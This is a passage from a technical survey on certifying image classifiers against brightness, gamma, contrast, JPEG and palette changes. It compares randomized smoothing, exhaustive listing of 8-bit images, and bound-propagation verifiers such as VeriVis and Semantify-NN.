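Large images remain difficult to certify, though. On a 224 by 224 colour image, the same 35 factors leave a gap of 0.71, and rounding adds at most 0.76. A finer grid reduces the gap but not the rounding error. Even with an infinitely fine grid, pixel noise of σ = 0.5 would require a vote share of 94% at every setting. This much noise also lowers accuracy. In the ImageNet rotation tests of Li and colleagues, a classifier smoothed with σ = 0.5 labelled only 46.2% of unaltered images correctly.

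An allowance of 0.76 may be too cautious, since typical rounding errors come to about 0.44. A defender who has the original image could also use the fact that varying γ produces only finitely many different 8-bit images.

### When the original is missing

The grid begins with the original picture, which a deployed classifier normally does not have. For this reason, Fischer and colleagues consider an earlier version of Li and colleagues' method impractical as a defence.

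The defender has only the received picture, so the certificate has to cover every original it could have come from. Zargarbashi and colleagues call this set of possible originals the inverse ball. For pixel changes within an ℓ2 radius, the inverse ball has the same shape as the ball around the original, so the certificate stays the same. For gamma changes, the shapes differ. If the attacker may use gamma factors from 0.71 to 1.33, undoing the attack takes factors from 0.75 to 1.41, and the certificate around the received picture has to cover that second range.

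This makes the double-smoothing results less useful than they appear. With 40 gamma factors and α = 0.001, the widest possible certificate runs from 0.67 to 1.38. It does not reach 1.41, so no received picture could be certified against the full attack range, even though 13% of the originals were. With α = 0.01, a unanimous vote would be enough to certify a received picture against that range.

Lost information also makes the attack hard to reverse. Fischer and colleagues' individual version handles this with interval arithmetic. For each pixel, the program computes the lowest and highest original values that could have led to the received picture, for any parameter the attacker might have used, and then bounds the conversion error over all those originals. On MNIST digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, the smoothed classifier labelled 98% of the attacked pictures correctly, and for 76% of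 these the program proved that the original had the same label. The analysis took about one second per picture, and the smoothing took 45. The intervals can become so wide that the bound on the error is too large to be useful.

For gamma the intervals are easy to compute, because each pixel depends only on its original value. If a received picture contains level 1 and the attacker used γ = 1.33, the original level was 3, 4 or 5. The received levels also limit the possible values of γ. Any γ below 0.926 lifts level 1 to level 2 or higher, so if a received picture contains level 1, γ must have been larger than that. Muravev and Petiushko describe the individual guarantee for gamma but report only distributional results.

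The grid can also work on the received picture if the range of gamma is narrow. If the attacker applied a factor between 0.86 and 1.15 to an 8-bit original and saved the result, applying the inverse factor to the received picture recovers every original value to within one level. The worst case is an original value of 1, which the attack can round to 0. An error of one level on every value is an ℓ2 distance of 0.217 on a 32 by 32 colour image.

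The defender does not know the inverse factor, but it lies between 0.87 and 1.16. A grid of 35 factors over this range again leaves a gap of about 0.10, so the radius at each grid point must exceed 0.32. With σ = 0.25, that requires a vote share of 90%, which 65 noisy versions are enough to establish if they all get the same label. If all 35 corrected pictures get the same label, the original and the received picture must both have that label.

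The whole check needs at least 2,275 runs of the network, close to the 2,000 in the double-smoothing experiment, and its guarantee applies to the picture being checked. None of these teams tested the combination, so it is unknown how many CIFAR-10 pictures would pass. At 224 by 224 pixels, the allowance of one level per value alone comes to 1.52, so the method is realistic only for small pictures.

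## Checks without random sampling: listing every image and bounding the network

Rounding breaks the composition rule for gamma, but it also means that an attacker using a one-parameter change can make only finitely many 8-bit pictures from an 8-bit original. A defender who has the original can generate them all, run the network on each one and see whether the label ever changes. This check needs no composition rule and no allowance for conversion error or unlucky sampling, and it works on an ordinary network without smoothing.

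### Counting the possible pictures

A brightness shift of b changes every pixel level by 255·b, rounded to a whole number. Shifts between −0.4 and 0.4 therefore give whole-level shifts from −102 to 102, or 205 images including the unchanged one. Clipping adds no images, because each whole-level shift still produces exactly one.

Gamma correction turns level L into 255·(L/255)^γ before rounding. As γ increases, this number falls smoothly, but the stored level changes only when the number passes a boundary halfway between two levels. For the boundary between m and m + 1, that happens at

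γ = ln((m + ½)/255) / ln(L/255).

Level 50, for example, drops to 49 at γ = 1.006. It is stored as 63 at γ = 0.86 and as 39 at γ = 1.15, so it has 24 breakpoints in that range. The saved image stays the same between neighbouring breakpoints in the combined list for all levels, so one test per gap is enough.

Adding up the crossings for all levels gives approximately

255² · (1/(1 + γ₁) − 1/(1 + γ₂))

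breakpoints between γ₁ and γ₂. That comes to about 4,700 for the range from 0.86 to 1.15 and about 10,100 for 0.71 to 1.33. The count does not depend on resolution, because all pixels with the same level change together. A picture that uses only some of the 256 levels has fewer breakpoints.

For a contrast factor c, the breakpoints lie at c = (m + ½)/L, and there are at most about 22,300 of them between 0.6 and 1.4. Several levels can reach a boundary at the same factor, and because common software rounds halves to the nearest even number, some may round down while others round up. At c = 1.25, level 2 becomes 2.5 and rounds to 2, while level 6 becomes 7.5 and rounds to 8. Just below 1.25 the two levels become 2 and 7, and just above it they become 3 and 8. The combination of 2 and 8 occurs only at exactly 1.25, so a complete list of images has to include those at the breakpoints themselves.

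For brightness, listing every image takes 205 runs of the network, whereas Li and colleagues used 100,000 for smoothing. For gamma from 0.71 to 1.33, listing takes about five times as many runs as the double smoothing that certified 13% to 20% of CIFAR-10 images. Muravev and Petiushko did not try listing, but they found that an unsmoothed network trained on gamma-corrected images was almost as robust as their smoothed one. Listing might therefore certify far more than 20%.

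### VeriVis

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents VeriVis, a program built on this idea. It covers twelve changes: brightness, contrast, average smoothing, median smoothing, erosion, dilation, occlusion, rotation, shear, scaling, translation and reflection. It does not cover gamma correction.

VeriVis treats the network as a black box, so Pei and colleagues could test five commercial image-recognition services as well as six ImageNet classifiers and four networks that steer a car. The table gives their results for the ImageNet classifiers. The last column shows the average number of settings that changed a picture's label, across ten pictures, for the least and most affected networks.

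| Change | Range | Settings to check, at most | Time per picture (VGG-19) | Settings that changed the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±100 levels | 200 | 5 s | 22 to 43 |
| Contrast | factor 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 225 s | 3,219 to 8,596 |

VGG-19 was the slowest of the six, and the tests ran on a laptop with one graphics card. At that speed, listing every gamma image would take about half a minute for the narrower range and just over a minute for the wider one.

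Pei and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in which brightness settings changed the label, so testing only the darkest and brightest versions would not have been enough. By listing every setting, they also found up to 64.8 times as many label-changing settings as a search guided by the network's gradients. This is a good argument for listing when the aim is a proof, but it has little bearing on attacks, since an attacker needs only one such setting.

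The headline figure for VeriVis, about 31.7% of test images verified, matches the average of four results for one network, MobileNet, under median smoothing, erosion, dilation and reflection. It does not describe brightness or contrast.

The contrast check also has a small gap. Pei and colleagues test factors of the form m/n, with m and n between 0 and 255. These are the right breakpoints if the software drops the fractional part of each new level, but not if it rounds to the nearest level. With rounding, a factor of 0.998035 lowers level 255 to 254 and leaves all other levels unchanged. No fraction m/n produces that image, because the largest one below 1, 254/255, lowers every level from 128 upwards. Testing factors of the form (m + ½)/n instead includes the missed images.

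### Is listing impossible for continuous parameters?

Later papers reject listing every image for most of these changes. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019), Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues argue that enumerating brightness, contrast or hue settings is impossible because the parameters are real numbers. Li and colleagues also call enumeration infeasible in general, and compare their method with VeriVis only on translation.

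Both are right about images with exact real values, but the objection fails for stored images, which are the usual case, because parameters that are close enough produce the same file.

The translation results do show a real advantage of smoothing, though. Li and colleagues applied listing to their own trained networks:

| Data | Largest shift | Certified by listing | Certified by smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
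| MNIST | 8 pixels | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 pixels | 65.0% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet | 100 pixels | 43.2% | 50.0% |

Listing is exact, so if both methods had checked the same classifier, listing would have certified every picture with a valid smoothing certificate. Listing must therefore have checked the network alone, while smoothing checked the vote, which overrules mistakes at isolated positions. The same could happen with brightness. If a network mislabels a picture at only two of the 205 shifts, it fails the listing check, but its smoothed version may well pass.

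### Where the list becomes too long

When contrast and brightness both change, the length of the list depends on when the values are rounded. If the attacker saves the picture after changing the contrast and again after changing the brightness, up to 22,300 contrast results combine with 205 brightness shifts to give up to 4.6 million pictures. At VeriVis's speed, checking them all would take about nine hours. Pei and colleagues multiply the lists this way when they combine changes.

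If the attacker applies both changes before saving once, there are many more possibilities. Each one maps old levels to new ones along a straight line, with the values rounded. For contrast factors from 0.6 to 1.4 and shifts within ±0.4, the approximate formula gives 270 million such lines, before clipping makes some of them identical. Checking that many would take about three weeks per picture.

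Separate settings for red, green and blue have a similar effect. Three independent brightness shifts give 205³, or 8.6 million, pictures, and three gamma factors between 0.86 and 1.15 give about 100 billion. Pixel noise makes listing every picture impossible. If each value in a 32 by 32 colour picture can stay the same or move one level up or down, the number of possible pictures has 1,466 digits.

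The defender also needs the original picture. For brightness, the defender can instead list every possible original by subtracting each of the 205 shifts, provided the received picture contains no level 0 or 255, so that nothing was clipped. Gamma correction, however, merges dark levels. If a received level has three possible originals, as level 1 did in the earlier example, a hundred values at that level allow 3^100 combinations for a single gamma factor.

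### Carrying a whole range through the network

Bound propagation checks the whole parameter range by calculation instead of listing every image. The picture is fixed, and the network's input is the parameter b, k or γ, which an extra first layer turns into pixel values. A program called a verifier then calculates, layer by layer, lower and upper limits for every number in the network. If these limits show that the score for "frog" stays above all other scores throughout the range, the label cannot change.

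The simplest bounds are intervals, which lose a lot of information. For example, a network might label a two-pixel picture "frog" if the first pixel is brighter than the second. If the pixels are 0.5 and 0.4, a brightness shift moves both equally, so the difference stays at 0.1 and the label never changes. For shifts between −0.2 and 0.2, the first pixel lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.2 and 0.6. Subtracting these intervals gives a difference between −0.3 and 0.5. The verifier can't prove that the label stays the same, because the intervals allow the first pixel to darken while the second brightens.

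The verifier can prove the label for the whole range by splitting the range into parts and proving the label for each. With five parts of width 0.08, each pixel moves by at most 0.08 within a part, so the difference lies between 0.02 and 0.18 and the proof succeeds. With four parts, the lower limit is exactly 0 and the proof fails.

A better method is to keep the formulas 0.5 + b and 0.4 + b. Subtracting them cancels b and gives 0.1 without any splitting. Verifiers do this with linear bounds, which keep each number in the network between two straight-line functions of the input.

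Straight lines stop being exact at the network's activation functions. The most common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0. If its input b is between −0.2 and 0.2, the lowest straight line above the ReLU is 0.5·b + 0.1, which gives 0.1 at b = 0, where the true output is 0. Errors like this build up over many layers. Splitting the range at b = 0 removes the error, because the ReLU is a straight line on each side. A branch-and-bound verifier keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

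Gamma correction fits the same scheme. For a pixel value x between 0 and 1 and γ between γ₁ and γ₂,

x^γ₂ ≤ x^γ ≤ x^γ₁.

For x = 0.5 and γ from 0.86 to 1.15, the interval for x^γ runs from 0.451 to 0.551. Linear bounds are much tighter. Because x^γ is convex in γ, the line through its end points lies above it and the tangent at the midpoint lies below it. Here the two lines are less than 0.003 apart, which is under one 8-bit level. To allow for 8-bit storage, the verifier can widen each pixel's limits by half a level. It can also handle contrast and brightness together, since a second parameter adds only one more input.

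### Semantify-NN

Mohapatra and colleagues turned the extra layer into a method they call Semantify-NN. For contrast and brightness, the layer computes

min(max((1 + c)x + b, 0), 1),

which includes clipping. Two ReLUs reproduce this exactly: ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), where z = (1 + c)x + b. For z = 1.26 this gives 1.26 − 0.26 = 1. The pixel values become part of the layer's weights, so existing verifiers for small pixel changes can run on the extended network with b and c as the only inputs.

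To see how much the shared parameter helps, Mohapatra and colleagues compared it with separate intervals for each pixel. They used changes in hue, saturation and lightness, the three coordinates of the HSL colour model. These are the average certified ranges for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with hue converted to degrees:

| Method | Hue | Saturation | Lightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel-change limit for the whole picture | 0.4° | 0.003 | 0.001 |
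| Separate interval for each pixel | 2.8° | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| Extra layer | 24° | 0.169 | 0.080 |
| Extra layer and splitting | 108° | 0.389 | 0.273 |
| Smallest change found by a grid search that fools the network | 118° | 0.404 | 0.303 |

For lightness, the separate intervals certify about half a level of an 8-bit file. The extra layer raises this to 20 levels, and splitting raises it to 70. The grid search found misclassifications at 77 levels on average, so little room for improvement remains. However, the tests tried to rule out only one randomly chosen wrong label at a time, which is easier than ruling out all of them. The CIFAR-10 networks also had a clean accuracy of only 60% to 70%, far below the 88.6% of the ordinary ResNet-110 in the smoothing experiments.

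Splitting the range is also necessary for a more basic reason. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if one set of linear bounds certifies several pictures at once, it also certifies every mixture of them. This doesn't matter for brightness without clipping, because the average of two brightened pictures is another brightened version of the same picture. But a mixture of gamma-corrected pictures may not be a gamma-corrected picture. For example, averaging the results of γ = 0.5 and γ = 2 turns pixels of 0.2 and 0.8 into 0.244 and 0.767, but the gamma factor that turns 0.2 into 0.244 would turn 0.8 into 0.822. If the network mislabels such a mixture, one set of linear bounds cannot certify the whole range, even if the network labels every gamma-corrected version correctly. Over a narrow part of the range, mixtures differ much less from real gamma corrections.

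### The comparison from 2021

Li and colleagues compared their smoothing with three such methods on combined contrast and brightness changes. One of the three, DeepG, was designed mainly for geometric changes such as rotation. As *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains, it builds an over-approximation of all the pictures a change can produce and passes it to DeepPoly, a verifier based on linear bounds. The ranges in the comparison are unequal:

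| Method | Data | Contrast | Brightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | MNIST | ±50% | ±50% | 97.6% |
| Semantify-NN | MNIST | ±5% | ±50% | at most 74% |
| DeepG | MNIST | ±30% | ±30% | at most 0.4% |
| Intervals | MNIST | ±30% | ±30% | 0.0% |
| Smoothing | CIFAR-10 | ±40% | ±40% | 82.4% |
| DeepG | CIFAR-10 | ±30% | ±30% | 0.0% |
| Intervals | CIFAR-10 | ±30% | ±30% | 0.0% |

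Smoothing had by far the best results, even though it was tested on the widest ranges. The 74% for Semantify-NN is an upper limit that Li and colleagues calculated from the average certified range in its paper, because they knew of no public code. By Markov's inequality, the share of pictures certified up to 0.5 can be at most the average range divided by 0.5. A limit of 74% corresponds to an average of 0.37. If every picture had exactly that range, none would be certified up to 0.5, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 74%.

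Li and colleagues tested DeepG and intervals on the networks that came with DeepG's code, and adjusted DeepG to take roughly 1,000 seconds per picture. For smoothing, they trained their own networks on randomly changed pictures. The near-zero scores therefore reflect the networks as well as the verifiers. The 0% for intervals is unsurprising in any case, because with brightness changes of ±0.3 alone, intervals allow the darker of two pixels to become the brighter one whenever they differ by less than 0.6.

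A successful proof by bound propagation has no error probability α and applies to the network itself, so classifying a picture takes one run instead of a vote over many runs. Smoothing proves more about large networks because it uses only their outputs.

### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Newer verifiers have better bounds and run on graphics cards. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes two entries that suit brightness. Bright, from the University of Kent, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. It is still under development and supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. CORA uses zonotopes, which represent each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. The pixel values 0.5 + b and 0.4 + b form a zonotope with one unknown, b, so the representation records that both pixels change by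 the same amount.

The evidence on brightness and contrast comes from specialised tasks. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies keypoint detectors, which are networks that locate particular points on an object. It turns the check into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The method proved robustness about as often for moderate brightness and contrast changes as for small patches covering part of the image.

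*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies the α,β-CROWN verifier to networks that control a car. The brightness ranges were 80–120%, 60–140% and 50–150% of the original, and each check took less than a second. A ResNet-18 tended to do better than a smaller network from Nvidia on the two narrower ranges. The brightness changes came from data sets of randomly brightened pictures, not from a formula in the first layer, so it is doubtful whether the proofs cover every brightness setting in the range.

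Proofs are useful in aviation because regulators may demand evidence of robustness before they approve a system. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) uses the verifier Marabou to examine an Airbus prototype under three common kinds of image change. Its search for the largest safe range can skip many checks because robustness is monotonic. A proof for one range also covers every smaller range, and a failure in one range is also a failure in every larger one. The paper leaves simultaneous brightness and contrast changes, larger networks and higher resolution to later work.

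More recent work linked to aviation has focused on geometric transformations. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, presents a faster and more precise successor to DeepG for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers changes of viewpoint.

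Object detection shows how small the networks still have to be. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a version of the detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller main network and pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. A proof succeeds if at least one predicted box still finds the same object with enough confidence after any pixel change within a set limit. The benchmark does not test brightness, although adding a layer like Semantify-NN's would make that possible. None of these works proves robustness to brightness for a classifier of the size that Li and colleagues certified on ImageNet.

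### Smoothing with a finite set of noise values

Smoothing can also work without random sampling. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) replaces the random draws with a list short enough for the classifier to be run on every entry. Its certificates cover changes up to a given ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two images' pixel values.

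Instead of adding noise to a pixel value x, the defender draws a threshold s uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ sets the strength of the noise. If s is below 1, it splits the range of pixel values into two parts, and the middle of the part that contains x replaces x. For x = 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 gives 0.25 and a threshold of 0.2 gives 0.6. If s is 1 or more, the pixel becomes 0.5 and carries no information. (This is the version for λ ≥ 0.5. For smaller λ, several thresholds split the range.)

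The proof is short. If an attacker changes a pixel by δ, the network receives a different value only when the threshold falls between the old value and the new one, which has probability |δ|/(2λ). The probability that any pixel in the picture differs is at most the sum of these probabilities, or the ℓ1 distance divided by 2λ. No label's share of the vote can change by more than that. The leading label therefore stays ahead as long as the ℓ1 distance is below

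λ · (p_A − p_B).

Adding up the probabilities is valid even if the thresholds of different pixels depend on one another. Levine and Feizi therefore give each pixel a fixed offset and shift all thresholds by the same random amount, wrapping around to 0 when they pass 2λ. In an 8-bit image, only the two levels a threshold falls between matter, so the shift has 2λ·255 possible values. The defender runs the network on all of them and obtains p_A and p_B exactly.

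At the highest noise level in the CIFAR-10 tests, λ = 6.06, this takes 3,091 runs, compared with 100,000 samples for the best earlier method. The time per image fell from 13.44 to 0.41 seconds, and certified accuracy at an ℓ1 distance of 4 rose from 27% to 36%.

These certificates are no use against brightness or gamma changes. An ℓ1 distance of 4, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, allows each value to shift by only a third of a level.

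But a finite list also works for brightness. The defender can shift the received picture by every whole number of levels from −204 to 204, run the network on all 409 copies and count the votes. If the attacker has shifted the picture by up to 102 levels without clipping, at least 307 of the 409 copies are identical to copies made from the original. Each label can therefore gain or lose at most 102 votes, so a lead of more than 204 votes proves that the label stays the same. If only one other label receives votes, the winner needs at least 307 votes, or 75%.

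This check covers the same ±0.4 range as the ImageNet certificate of Li and colleagues, but it needs 409 runs instead of 100,000 and has no error probability. It also works on the received image, because the guarantee holds in both directions. However, the network must handle shifts of up to 0.8, and clipping may happen only after the defender's shift.

For gamma, listing every possible image removes the sampling error but not the conversion error. If the defender's program rounds each corrected copy to 8 bits, all gamma factors from zero to infinity produce at most 64,771 different copies of a picture. The program can run the network on each copy and add up the probabilities of the gamma factors whose copies are classified as "frog", which gives p_A exactly. But if the attacker has already saved a gamma-corrected file, the rounding in that file still breaks the composition rule.

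## JPEG compression and reduced palettes

JPEG compression and palette reduction both round image data and cannot be inverted, so the composition rules behind smoothing do not apply to them. A defender can still list the possible output images or bound their distance from the original. Which approach is practical depends on how much the defender knows about the software that saved the file.

### From pixels to coefficients and back

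An encoder turns a colour picture into a JPEG file in five steps:

1. It converts red, green and blue into a brightness value, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and two colour differences proportional to B − Y and R − Y.
2. It usually averages the colour differences over squares of two by two pixels, because people see fine detail mainly in brightness. This step is called chroma subsampling.
3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values, subtracts 128 from each value and applies the discrete cosine transform. The first of the resulting 64 coefficients is proportional to the block's average, and the others measure how strongly the block contains wave patterns of increasing fineness.
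4. It divides each coefficient by the matching entry in a table and rounds the result to a whole number. Brightness and colour normally have separate tables.
5. It packs the whole numbers into a file without further loss.

The decoder multiplies the stored numbers by the table entries, inverts the transform, enlarges the colour channels, converts back to red, green and blue, then rounds the values to integers and clips them to the range 0 to 255.

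Colour conversion and the cosine transform are reversible in exact arithmetic, so nearly all the loss comes from subsampling and from rounding the coefficients. Subsampling alone can change a picture visibly. If one pixel in a 2×2 block is pure red (1, 0, 0) and the others are black, averaging the colour differences turns the red pixel into (0.47, 0.22, 0.22) and the black ones into (0.18, 0, 0).

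Rounding the coefficients does less harm to simple blocks. For example, a grey block whose left half is at level 60 and right half at level 200 has only five non-zero coefficients, which are 16, −507, 178, −119 and 101. Rounding with the standard brightness table at quality 50 changes them to 16, −506, 176, −120 and 122. Only the last coefficient, which represents the finest pattern, changes by more than 2, and no pixel changes by more than about five levels.

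### Saving a picture twice

As in the earlier example with multiples of 7 and 3, saving an image twice at different quality settings generally does not give the same result as saving it once. If the image is cropped by a few pixels on the left between saves, the second encoder also divides it into different blocks.

Saving a JPEG a second time at the same setting often does no further damage. After the first save, each coefficient is a multiple of its table entry, and only the decoder's rounding of pixel values disturbs it. Rounding moves each of the 64 pixels in a block by at most half a level, which changes a coefficient by at most 4. The smallest entry in the standard brightness table at quality 50 is 10, so a coefficient would have to move by at least 5 to round to a different multiple. A second save at quality 50 therefore leaves a grey picture unchanged, provided the decoder did not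 clip any pixel values.

Benchmark images have usually been compressed at least once already. Ma and colleagues found that nearly 80% of ImageNet's training images use the JPEG quantisation table for quality 96. A certificate for JPEG compression of an ImageNet image therefore usually covers a second compression.

### Listing the settings of a known encoder

If the attacker uses one known encoder and the defender has the original image, the defender can compress it at every quality setting and run the network on each result. The common libjpeg library treats quality 0 as 1, so this takes 100 runs. Encoders may also differ in how they subsample colour and how they calculate the cosine transform. Three versions of each would raise the number of files to 900. Saving the image twice in a row with one fixed encoder would give 10,000.

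Certified accuracy found by listing the settings cannot exceed the network's accuracy at the worst setting. Ma and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 that also uses the table's entries. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 93.7% at quality 90, 91.0% at quality 50 and 81.2% at quality 10. If the attacker may go down to quality 10, listing could certify at most 81.2% of the test pictures for this network, and possibly fewer, because different pictures may fail at different settings.

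Listing every possible JPEG quantisation table is impossible if the attacker can choose the entries. There are 128 entries, 64 for brightness and 64 for colour, and each can be any whole number from 1 to 255. Ma and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at 255^128, which has 309 digits.

### Bounding the error of an unknown encoder

When the quantisation table is unknown, the defender can bound the ℓ2 distance between the original and compressed images and compare it with the radius certified against pixel noise. Rounding changes each coefficient by at most half its table entry. The cosine transform preserves ℓ2 distance, so the ℓ2 error in a block's pixels is at most half the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the standard brightness table at quality 50, the squared entries sum to 288,028, so the bound for each block is 268 levels, or 1.05 when pixel values are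 scaled from 0 to 1.

A 32 by 32 pixel image has 16 blocks, which multiplies the bound by √16 = 4, and a 224 by 224 pixel image has 784 blocks, which multiplies it by √784 = 28. The table shows the result for grey images.

| Quality | One block | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.05 | 4.2 | 29 |
| 75 | 0.53 | 2.1 | 15 |
| 90 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 5.9 |
| 95 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.44 |

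Rounding the decoded pixels adds at most another 0.063 on the small image and 0.44 on the large one. Clipping adds nothing, because it can only bring a pixel closer to its original value, which lies within the range.

A small grey image at quality 95 or above can be certified using pixel noise of σ = 0.25 if the vote share reaches 97.4%. The large image at quality 50 would need σ of about 10, even with a vote share of 99.9%. Colour makes the bound worse. An error in brightness appears equally in red, green and blue, which multiplies it by √3, and subsampling adds an error that the tables do not limit.

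Few real blocks come near this bound. The block with the sharp edge has an error of 0.083 at quality 50, less than a tenth of the bound. A block would reach the bound only if every coefficient lay halfway between two multiples of its table entry. One such block is a grainy texture whose pixels have a standard deviation of 34 levels, and the encoder could turn it into flat grey.

*Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports a measured error for comparison. Over 300 ImageNet pictures, JPEG compression gave an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 24.33 decibels. This corresponds to a typical error of 0.061 per pixel value, or an ℓ2 distance of 13.6 for a 224 by 224 grey image. That is less than half the bound for quality 50, even though the compression was probably quite heavy, since the setting used was the one that best undid adversarial attacks. The comparison is rough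 because the paper does not state the exact setting.

A defender who has the original can tighten the bound. Zero is a multiple of every table entry, so rounding never moves a coefficient c by more than |c|. If the attacker's table entries are no larger than known limits q, the error in each coefficient is at most the smaller of |c| and q/2. Using the quality-50 table's entries as the limits lowers the bound for the edge block from 1.05 to 0.15. A 32 by 32 image made of 16 such blocks would need a certified radius of 0.67, which requires a vote share of 99.6% with σ = 0.25. For 784 such blocks the radius would be 4.7, which is still too large to certify at that noise level.

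A defender who doesn't have the original image can use the quantisation table stored in the JPEG file. If the encoder saved a greyscale image only once, each original coefficient lies within half the corresponding table entry of the received one, apart from small arithmetic errors. A verifier that propagates bounds through the network could start from these intervals, because the inverse cosine transform is one more linear layer.

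The defender could also match the smoothing noise to the quantisation table, adding more noise to coefficients with larger entries. If the noise has a separate standard deviation σᵢ on each coefficient, the label is stable when the errors eᵢ satisfy √(Σ(eᵢ/σᵢ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p_A). For a 32 by 32 grey image at quality 50 and p_A = 0.999, equal noise on all coefficients would need a standard deviation of 347 levels. Noise proportional to the table would need only 52 to 83 levels on coefficients with entries of 10 to 16, which mostly represent the broad patterns that make a picture recognisable. It would obscure the finest patterns, and an experiment would be needed to find out whether a network could still classify such images.

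### Learned imitations and random encoders

As of October 2026, no certificate for JPEG compression itself appears to have been published. The closest work certifies networks against a learned approximation of an image change, as *GSmooth* does for blur and pixelation.

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a generator on pairs of original and altered pictures. The generator g takes a picture x and a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, and produces an altered version of x. The set of changes to defend against is then

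S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε},

so a simple ball of codes stands in for a change that nobody can write as a formula. They applied this to the common corruptions of CIFAR-10, a standard collection that includes JPEG compression, and used the learned sets for randomised smoothing.

Such a certificate covers the generator's outputs, which may differ from an encoder's. Wong and Kolter therefore measure how closely the best code reproduces a real altered picture, and report an average error of 0.005 for the CIFAR-10 corruptions. If this is a mean squared error per pixel value, as their definitions suggest, it corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 3.9 on a 32 by 32 colour image. A certificate for the learned set would then guarantee little about the real files unless it also covered this gap.

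*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) places a generator in front of the classifier and uses a verifier to check whether the combined network gives the correct label for every code in the allowed set. The sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, is hard to approximate with straight lines, so the method starts with rough bounds and refines them wherever they produce a false counterexample. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that this is significantly more precise than existing techniques on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The related benchmark in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) uses shear, a slanting distortion, on MNIST digits. Verifying robustness to JPEG compression on photographs would require a much better generator and a verifier that can handle larger networks.

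If nobody chose the encoder maliciously, it may be enough to bound the probability that a random change alters the label, as CC-Cert does. The defender would draw quantisation tables at random from those in use, and could include any combination of subsampling, cropping and repeated saves.

### Fewer bits and small palettes

Reducing the bits per channel is the easiest change in this section to certify because the possible results can all be listed. An 8-bit picture has only seven coarser versions if all channels use the same depth, and 511 if red, green and blue can have different depths. If the defender doesn't know whether the software rounds to the nearest level or always rounds down, they could list the versions for both.

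A palette is a short list of complete colours, and each pixel takes one of them, usually the nearest. Unlike a bit depth, the palette often depends on the picture. MedianCut, a traditional method, repeatedly splits the picture's colours into groups and gives each group one colour. If the program is known and accepts any number of colours from 2 to 256, there are again only 255 possible settings.

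If the attacker may choose the colours, there are 140 trillion possible two-colour palettes, so the defender needs a distance bound. If every pixel is within a distance r of a palette colour, a 32 by 32 picture moves by at most 32r, because it has 1,024 pixels and the square root of 1,024 is 32. With r = 0.05, the bound is 1.6, about twice the radius of 0.77 from the earlier example of a very confident classifier.

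The loss of accuracy depends heavily on how the software picks the colours. *Learning to Structure an Image with Few Colors* (Hou, Zheng and Gould, 2020) presents ColorCNN, a network that reduces a picture to a few colours while keeping it recognisable to a given classifier. For each pixel, the network calculates a probability for every palette entry and picks the most likely one. Each palette colour is the average of the original pixels assigned to it. During training, the classifier stays fixed, and each pixel is instead a weighted mix of all the palette colours, because picking a single colour gives no useful gradient.

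These are the results for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with only two colours per picture:

| Data | Original pictures | Two colours, ColorCNN | Gain over traditional methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.8% | 82.1% | 37.6 points |
| STL-10 | 73.8% | 52.3% | 9.6 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50.2% | 26.0% | 14.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.5% | 24.8% | 8.6 points |

The 82.1% figure shows how little colour a picture needs when ColorCNN has learned to choose the pixels and colours that help the classifier. It does not measure robustness to palette reduction, since an attacker would choose them to hurt the classifier and an ordinary image program takes no account of it. Hou and colleagues also found that stronger classifiers did worse than weaker ones on pictures with extremely few colours, so higher accuracy on clean images does not imply higher accuracy on these.

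The first version of ColorCNN did worse than traditional methods with larger palettes. In *Learning to Structure an Image with Few Colors and Beyond*, Hou, Zheng and Gould (2022) therefore trained a successor, ColorCNN+, to also imitate how MedianCut groups pixels. They tested it on Pascal VOC 2012, where a picture can contain several objects and counts as correct only if the classifier finds all of its labels. The ResNet-18 classifier was 30.5% accurate on the original pictures.

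| Colours | MedianCut | ColorCNN+ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.6% | 13.1% |
| 4 | 18.0% | 21.5% |
| 8 | 23.4% | 25.8% |
| 16 | 26.6% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 28.3% | 30.2% |
| 64 | 29.1% | 31.0% |

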